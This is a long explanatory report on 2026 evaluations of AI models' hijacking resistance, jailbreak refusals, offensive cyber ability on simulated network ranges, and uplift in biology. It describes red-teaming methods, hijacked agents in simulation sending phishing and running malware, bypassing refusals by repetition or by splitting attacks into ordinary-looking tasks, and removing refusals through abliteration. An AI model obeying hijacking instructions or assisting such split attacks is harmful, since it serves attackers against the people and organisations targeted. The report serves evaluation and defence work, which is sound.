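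None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, but a developer can train a model to ignore attacks that are already public. CAISI therefore also used an automated red-teaming system, a program that keeps devising new attacks and adapts them to the model it is attacking. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of this than the other open-weight models and fewer than the American closed models. The automated test covered only one malicious task and one kind of data, with five separate runs, so it is weaker evidence of how GLM-5.2 would cope in other situations. For this reason, CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 was "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

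### Refusing a request and helping with a task

For the cyber safeguard test, CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with attacks, including developing exploits, sabotage and evading defences. Each request stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, so a model would have no good reason to help. Refusing an ambiguous request could be a mistake, because much cyber work is dual-use. Security staff also write exploits, for example to find out how serious a flaw is.

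CAISI gave each model the requests without a jailbreak, then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for that model. It used other AI models to grade whether each answer fully complied. CAISI also measured how many relevant details the answer contained, since a jailbroken model may agree to help but give a useless answer. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests, with and without a jailbreak. The most effective jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

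CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks to see whether it would refuse to work on them, and it never did. CAISI measured how many messages the model completed, out of a maximum of 300, before it refused to continue or a filter stopped it.

The contrast is most likely because GLM-5.2 reacts more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work involved. The 30 requests are openly malicious, while ExploitBench tasks require a working exploit but mention no plan to do harm with it. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with attacks when the request isn't openly malicious. This matters because a competent attacker has no reason to announce a criminal purpose, and could split an attack into tasks that resemble ordinary security work.

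Ten tasks from one benchmark are a small sample. A model that refused a fifth of such tasks at random would still accept ten in a row about one time in nine. The tasks also all concern the same piece of software, so GLM-5.2 might refuse more often if asked to attack, for example, a company's network. But the result is consistent with AISI's experience that safeguards barely interfered with its cyber tests on recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, and AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

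GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit tasks, but it captured only about a fifth of the flags on ExploitBench as a whole. The same lack of refusals would be more dangerous in a model as skilled as Mythos Preview.

### Biology questions

CAISI's biology safeguard test uses a private set of sensitive questions, and CAISI doesn't say how many there are. As in the cyber test, it measured how often each model answered fully and how much relevant detail the answers contained, with and without public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 answered less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. Jailbreaks often reduced the detail here too.

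The results describe GLM-5.2's caution, not the danger it poses, because the test does not measure accuracy. A long, confident and wrong answer can score as highly as a correct one. The published assessment includes general science tests but does not test GLM-5.2's knowledge of biological weapons or measure uplift. CAISI may have such results and have decided not to release them.

### Why the safeguard scores are a lower bound

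All of these safeguard tests use only prompts. Someone who has downloaded GLM-5.2 can also change its weights, for example through abliteration, which removes a model's tendency to refuse. CAISI didn't test any altered models, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone can misuse the model.

For example, an open-weight model might refuse 95% of harmful requests. That figure helps predict what happens when a casual user types a request into an unmodified copy. It is almost no help in predicting what a group with some technical skill could get from the model, because the group can remove the refusals once and then ask whatever it likes. A higher refusal rate would make the model safer against casual users but not against such a group.

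Safeguard scores for a closed model can also be too optimistic, because someone may later find a better jailbreak. But the developer can then improve its filters, ban the user or withdraw the model. AISI points out that open-weight developers permanently lose these options at release, since anyone can copy the model and run it on private systems that nobody monitors. AISI also notes that open models have benefits, such as privacy and low cost, and uses these models in its own safety research.

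For an open-weight model, the capability scores are a better guide to what a determined attacker could do than the safeguard scores. But good results on hijacking remain useful after the weights are public, because the user of an agent wants it to resist hijacking and has no reason to weaken that resistance.

### Comparison with the DeepSeek reports

CAISI had published much harsher findings about DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found the largest capability gaps in cyber and software tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and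 stole login details. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

GLM-5.2 did far better on security nine months later. No public attack hijacked it, and it refused most malicious cyber requests even when CAISI used the best of 30 jailbreaks. The tests had changed, so no 2026 figure is exactly comparable to the 94%. But CAISI also tested newer models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, alongside GLM-5.2, and found GLM-5.2 more robust. The improvement is therefore probably specific to Z.ai, so the 2025 findings can't be assumed to hold for every Chinese model, or the 2026 findings for every recent one.

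Readers also had reason to question the purpose of the 2025 report. Its press release quoted Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI is also supposed to support American leadership in AI, so it has an interest in the result. Scores CAISI published that December suggest that nationality only partly explains the cyber gap. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 scored 73.5% and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40%, but gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, scored only 49.5%. The assessment of GLM-5.2 is more even-handed in tone and credits the model for its resistance to hijacking.

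### The dispute over "eight months behind"

CAISI's best-known estimate is in its May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro. It judged the model to be about eight months behind the American frontier, because it was about as capable as GPT-5 had been at its release eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI and DeepSeek had chosen different tests, so they disagree mostly about which tests should count.

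One objection is that outsiders cannot check results from undisclosed benchmarks. CAISI named the two private ones, PortBench and a restricted set of abstract reasoning puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, gave the scores for both, and promised a fuller description of PortBench. Secrecy does keep the tasks out of training data. CAISI says it committed to the whole set of tests in advance. If one takes its word for it, that answers the charge of cherry-picking, but outsiders still cannot repeat the measurements.

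The gap was also large on a public test, CTF-Archive Diamond, where V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. But that result also has a weakness, because CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a subset of the challenges.

The objection to aggregation is harder to answer. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields (cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), but other weightings would be just as reasonable. Of the nine tests in the report's results table, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points or more on three and by seven or less on the other six. If only these nine are counted, those three carry half the total weight, because two of them are the only tests of cyber and abstract reasoning. A weighting based mainly on science and mathematics would show a much smaller gap. AISI, which looked only at cyber, put V4 Pro five months behind on its shorter tasks.

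To limit other sources of error, CAISI used the same agent software and comparable computing budgets for all models, followed DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published results. Its margin of error for V4 Pro was 28 points, which is small, since 28 extra points would raise a 50% chance of success to only 54%. But that margin covers only chance variation within the chosen tests, not the possibility that another sensible set of tests would have given a different result.

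The assessment of GLM-5.2 shows how much the choice of tests can matter. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight tests they had in common. On the eighth, CTF-Archive Diamond, GLM-5.2 led by seven points. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after V4 Pro, so if the two were equally capable, it should have been about ten months behind, but CAISI put it level with a model only six months older. The July results include ExploitBench but no scores for ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro had done worst, and this change probably explains some of the difference. The two estimates therefore shouldn't be read as evidence that Chinese developers closed the gap by two months.

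Expressing a gap in months can also mislead when progress is uneven. GLM-5.2 was four months behind in cyber, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared within those four months, in April 2026, and AISI counts their improvement among the largest it has observed. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored about three times as high as GLM-5.2, and GPT-5.5 about twice as high. The estimate in months helps defenders judge how long they might have before a capability becomes freely available, but the scores are a better measure of how much two models differ in what they can do today.

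### After the assessment

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, one day before CAISI published its results for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in joint tests by AISI and CAISI.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's description, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all the gains to further training of the model underlying GLM-5.2, and reports that scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that a CAISI assessment published on 17 September called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight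 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the finding in its title on a comparison of GLM-5.3 with the best closed models, using the research group Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

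## A simulated network attack: The Last Ones

The exploit and puzzle tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment each cover one part of an attack. An intruder in a company's network has to take dozens of actions on several machines and find another way forward when something fails. AISI measures this ability with cyber ranges, such as The Last Ones. No model had completed it before April 2026. By July, the two best models had completed it in six and seven out of ten attempts.

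### The range and its scoring

The Last Ones simulates a small corporate network with about 20 hosts (computers and servers) in four subnets (sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of the network. The model starts with access to the network, as if an attacker had already got in, and works without human help. During the attempt, it gets feedback only on whether it has completed the whole task, not on its progress (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). AISI counts the steps completed and averages them over several attempts, usually ten. SpecterOps, an American security company, designed and built AISI's first ranges (SpecterOps, *Cyber Ranges for AI*).

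The steps may not be equally hard, so a model that completes 16 of them hasn't necessarily done half the work. The average also doesn't show why a model stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the scores alone whether such a model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has trouble sustaining a long plan.

AISI has given two estimates of how long a human expert would need. Its first study of the range, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts and colleagues, 2026), put the time at 14 hours. AISI's later posts give 20 hours without explaining the change, so comparisons between a model's work on this range and expert hours are rough.

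### First scores and the effect of a larger budget

In Folkerts and colleagues' study, with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best attempt completed 22 steps. Models made little progress on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems (the computers that run physical equipment).

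Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. AISI's budgets count both the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. An agent rereads much of its earlier work each time it acts, so a long attempt can use tens of millions of tokens even if the model writes far fewer. When the record of that work becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the testing software replaces the older parts with a summary.

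Opus 4.6 got much further with more tokens. In AISI's tests of April 2026, it completed an average of 16 steps in ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, about six more than with 10 million tokens. The comparison is approximate because the two averages come from different publications. The gain is about three quarters of the improvement from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 at 10 million tokens. Anyone willing to pay for a longer attempt can get it without any extra skill.

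AISI had already found the same effect on shorter cyber tasks, in work with the security company Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. As a formula,

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(T),

where T is the number of tokens per attempt, b is the gain from each doubling, and a sets the starting level. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. A 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 5.4 points. Another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. The rule can only hold over a limited range, since no success rate can pass 100%.

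A test with a low token limit can miss an ability completely. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved with a limit of 10 million tokens but were solved with 50 million. AISI later reported that the most recent models scored even higher when allowed more than 100 million.

The effect is stronger in newer models. Older ones tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. From November 2025, AISI and Irregular found models that could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Comparing an old and a new model at a small budget can therefore understate the progress between them. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of performance against budget, to show what both someone with little money and a well-funded group could do. The curve may look different in other fields. AISI notes that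 METR's results suggest larger budgets may not keep helping on all software engineering tasks.

Long attempts are cheap for a government or a criminal group. AISI reports that a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Despite its low price, V4 Pro was poor value because it got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older. Testers' costs come from running many tasks several times on every new model.

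Irregular suggests choosing the budget that minimises the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Ten attempts at $85 each with three successes, for example, cost about $283 per success. This figure is very high when the budget is too small, because almost nothing succeeds, and rises again when the budget is too large, because the tester keeps paying for attempts that went wrong long ago. The budget with the lowest cost per success doesn't necessarily show the most a model can do.

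### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones from start to finish, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt. The three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

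It did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the range, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a later version from the same model's development. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, becoming the first model to complete both ranges. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI reported these results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

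Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that completes the range 45% of the time would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about a quarter of the time, and in six or more about as often. The rise from three to six could therefore be luck. The new checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it was stronger.

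A small gain in reliability also has a large effect when a task has many steps. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model with a 96.3% chance of completing each one would complete them all about 30% of the time. With a 98.4% chance per step, it would do so about 60% of the time. The real steps vary in difficulty, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement can double the number of complete solves.

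Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were also well above AISI's trend for time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete. In February 2026 AISI had estimated that the length of task models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of eight months. AISI kept the limit at 2.5 million tokens so that results would be comparable over the years, but this limit makes every model look weaker than it is.

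Even so, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each estimated at eight hours or more, in every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap. AISI had few long tasks and few human timings for them, so it could not say how far the two models' abilities extended, or whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results partly support the critics, because GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as often as the first checkpoint had. But a second company reaching the same level soon afterwards makes that level no less dangerous, and means that more people may soon have access to it.

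### Kimi K3

In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. NIST published the findings on 23 July. The model's hosting limited the choice of tests, so the assessment relies mainly on The Last Ones and ExploitBench.

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts. By then four publicly released closed models had also done so.

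| Model | Tokens per attempt | Average steps (of 32) | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading US models, July 2026 | 100 million | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

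Kimi K3's average is close to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older. Its single solve is weak evidence of how often it would succeed, since one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. But the solve shows that an attacker willing to run the model repeatedly could get it to complete an attack, at least on a network like this one.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, the browser exploit test from the GLM-5.2 assessment. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage, arbitrary code execution, on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3's overall score of 32% came entirely from earlier stages.

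A model can therefore finish The Last Ones without being able to build a complete browser exploit. The range depends more on finding existing weaknesses and using them to move from machine to machine, which is closer to how intruders work in a badly maintained network. ExploitBench better indicates the danger to organisations that keep their software up to date, because it measures a skill that attackers would need against them.

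AISI and CAISI also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. They had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the assessment doesn't compare those safeguards with Kimi K3's. Kimi K3's combined cyber score has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone.

### From the range to a real company

AISI concluded from the first solves only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to the network. NIST used almost the same words about Kimi K3. Both institutes said The Last Ones is easier than a real network in several ways.

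Nobody defends the range. A company's security staff can disconnect a machine, change passwords or shut an intruder out, which would force a model to start again or change its plan. The range also has no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alert, so a model can act conspicuously and fail repeatedly while losing only tokens. Doing the same on a monitored network would risk losing access altogether. A high score on the range may therefore reflect persistence that would be a handicap on a defended network.

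The range's makers also built in an attack path, so a route to the target always exists. A real network may have no such route, or the only one may require a weakness that nobody has found. The model starts inside the network, so the test skips the step of getting in, which is often hard.

Other features of the test make models look weaker than they might be in use. AISI stops each attempt at 100 million tokens, even though Mythos Preview was still improving at that point. The model also works alone, whereas a criminal group could have a skilled person watch it and correct its mistakes. These limits don't offset the test's lack of defenders, but they mean an attacker might achieve more than the score suggests.

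Whether alerts would have stopped the models depends partly on how good the alerts are. AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a test copy of its own systems while its usual detection tools were running, and one basic alerting system flagged nothing.

Evidence from real attacks was slow to appear. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that by late November the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The agency said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and attributed the rise largely to the wide availability of hacking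 software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This fits the institutes' narrow conclusion that weakly defended organisations were at risk, and attackers didn't need the strongest models to reach them.

### Ranges with defences

AISI had written in April that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It planned new ones with active monitoring, intrusion-detection software, and people or programs that respond to intruders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that tests should include active defenders. AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. In July, a comparison of an existing range with a new one across seven models and 122 attempts led to an incident that AISI had to investigate.

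The hardest range AISI has described is Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the security design. The range has separate networks for the company's office, management and research systems, stronger access controls than The Last Ones, and automated software that protects individual machines. AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of the research network, and it planted no route to that target.

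AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in a row are much firmer evidence than three in ten, because a model with a 75% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time.

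The range separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but it can rank the two successors only by speed and cost. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

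AISI was also struck that the models formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The designers had left no path to find, so the models could not have succeeded by searching for one. This matters for one of the main objections to The Last Ones.

But a mistake in the range's network settings gave the models an unintended advantage by letting them reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies now rely on.

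The most important omission is that nobody, human or AI, responded to the attack. In a median attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra, a security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the attack. Zero Energy shows that automated protection on individual machines did not stop the two models, but it can't show whether a competent team would have. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

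Other researchers have tested parts of this question. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, includes protective software on the target machines, and some models got past it. The security firm Alias Robotics, with the University of Naples and the company CYBER RANGES, built ranges in which an automated defender reacts during the attack. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that the attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%. The company has a commercial interest in showing that automated defence works, and its ranges differ from AISI's, so the figures don't show how GPT-6.2 Astra would have fared against such a defender.

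AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release, with the cyber safeguards switched off. The results support OpenAI's decision to place both Astra models at "Critical", a threshold in its framework for cyber capability. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day, urged organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack.

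## Biological risk: from question sets to laboratory trials

Biology has no equivalent of a cyber range, where testers can watch a model attempt a whole attack, and real biological attacks are so rare that there is little data for checking risk estimates. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) looked for a biological test that could serve the same purpose as The Last Ones, but found none that was still hard for the best models, widely accepted, and broad enough to cover the whole path to an attack. Testers therefore combine several partial measures. In the published studies, AI has helped novices a great deal with questions and written plans but much less with laboratory work.

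### What each kind of test measures

Knowledge questions are the easiest test to repeat on every new model. UK AISI has two private sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set. By late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% higher, or about 61%. These scores don't show whether a novice would know what to ask or notice a wrong answer.

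Troubleshooting questions describe an experiment that has gone wrong and ask why. They come closer to testing tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up through practice or from an experienced colleague. On AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best models about 83%. The first model overtook the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model AISI tested had done so. On AISI's questions that include photographs and are worded as a novice might word them, models overtook the experts in mid-2025. But test questions supply the relevant details, and a beginner in a laboratory may not realise that anything is wrong.

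In a planning test, the model writes a protocol, a full set of instructions for an experiment. AISI uses other models to mark each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means that something essential is missing. To check the scores, AISI tried out a selection of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, but a novice may not be able to follow even a protocol that works.

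In agent tasks, the model uses search tools and specialist software to do the computer work that comes before an experiment. AISI found that agents could locate the genetic data they needed in online databases without being told what to look for, but struggled to complete a design by themselves. It estimated that AI help might cut such work from weeks to days. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better than three quarters of the human participants in a test of biological sequence design. Anthropic treated this result as an early warning, not enough by itself to show a dangerous ability. Agent tasks end with a computer file, so they don't test the physical work.

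Only trials with people in a laboratory measure how much AI helps with hands-on laboratory work. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without AI, give both groups the same harmless task and compare the results. But newer models have usually come out by the time the findings appear, and participants get a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

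### Uplift in written plans and answers

AISI has published one uplift result with a margin of error. It asked people without a scientific background to write protocols for viral recovery (producing a virus from its genetic material). Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance alone.

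It is tempting to read this as "almost five times as likely", but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of chances. If p₁ is the share of people who succeed with AI and p₀ the share who succeed without it, then

odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)], and risk ratio = p₁ / p₀.

Most people understand "times as likely" to mean the risk ratio. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 34% of the AI group did, 3.4 times the internet group's rate. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the same odds ratio would mean that 82% of the AI group did, only 1.6 times the rate. AISI has not published the two success rates, the number of participants or the names of the models, so readers can't tell how large the practical difference was.

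Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), mainly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found a similar odds ratio in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight sets of biology tests, some lasting up to 13 hours. AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On a set of hard virology problems, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

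The novices did not get everything they could from the models. On a molecular biology test, they scored 25.3% with AI, while the best model working alone scored 49.2%. On one long virology task, the internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues think this is because everyone received the key research paper for that task, so nobody had to find it. If they are right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information, and a good librarian might have provided some of the same help. The virology result is less certain than the others, however, because the researchers left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to help.

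In an earlier trial, RAND randomly assigned teams to plan a biological attack on paper with or without a language model. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, point out that the study had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023.

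Anthropic has measured uplift as a ratio of scores. In a 2025 trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Human uplift trials*, 2025). The control group's score limits how high the ratio of scores can go. If people with only the internet earn 60% of the marks, the ratio can't go above 1.67, however good the AI is.

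These figures are therefore hard to compare, and even the meaning of "uplift" varies. RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), while AISI uses it for help that bad actors could get with harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI has occasionally used it for the improvement from one model version to the next. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes that developers publish the scores of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, along with ratios and confidence intervals. Readers could then calculate any of the measures.

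### Uplift in the laboratory

AISI also reports that, in its internal studies, novices with access to a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks. Those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI gives no success rates for this finding. It also mentions no comparison group, so the finding doesn't show that the novices needed the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks. Each could attend 39 four-hour sessions. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI, the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group had the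 latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

The participants attempted five tasks that together model the skills needed to produce a virus, using harmless materials. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks.

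Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant effect, but its results are compatible with anything from a large drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 6% of the time, just above the conventional 5% limit for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because the comparison excludes everyone who dropped out and the researchers tested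 several tasks without lowering the 5% limit to compensate.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance of any benefit at about 86%. They also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Analyses chosen after the fact deserve less trust than the main outcome, but these use far more information than the main outcome, which rests on nine successes. The results most likely reflect a modest benefit from AI.

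*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a common procedure that took three days. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the AI group completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were three in the internet group and four in the AI group. A laboratory test confirmed the protein for two of the three and three of the four.

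A difference of one or two people is too small to support a conclusion. Even if AI had no effect, a first-attempt result at least as favourable to AI as the pilot's would occur about a quarter of the time. Experts also gave hints to participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The researchers' observations are more useful than these results. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this, but its long answers slowed people down.

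### Why the results differ

| Study | What participants had to do | Internet only | With AI | Effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Write a feasible protocol | not published | not published | odds × 4.7 (2.8–7.9) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Solve biology problems on a computer | about 5% | over 17% | odds × 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Complete three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | chance × 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
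| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Complete a laboratory procedure at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | too few people to estimate |

Sample size explains part of the disagreement. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Because the actual rates were so low, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

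But the trial was large enough to make an effect as big as AISI's estimate unlikely. If AI had multiplied the odds of completing the core tasks by 4.7, the internet group's 6.6% would have become about 25% in the AI group, or 19 people instead of four. The top of the trial's interval is equivalent to only about 17%. The bottom of AISI's interval, an odds ratio of 2.8, would give about 16%, just within the trial's range. Both intervals can therefore contain the same true effect only if AISI's estimate is much too high and Hong and colleagues' is much too low.

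The models' age doesn't explain the gap either. Zhang and colleagues' novices used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues' participants had access to all three. With largely the same models, Zhang and colleagues found a large effect on computer-based tasks, while Hong and colleagues found little or none in the laboratory. The Los Alamos pilot used an older model than either study.

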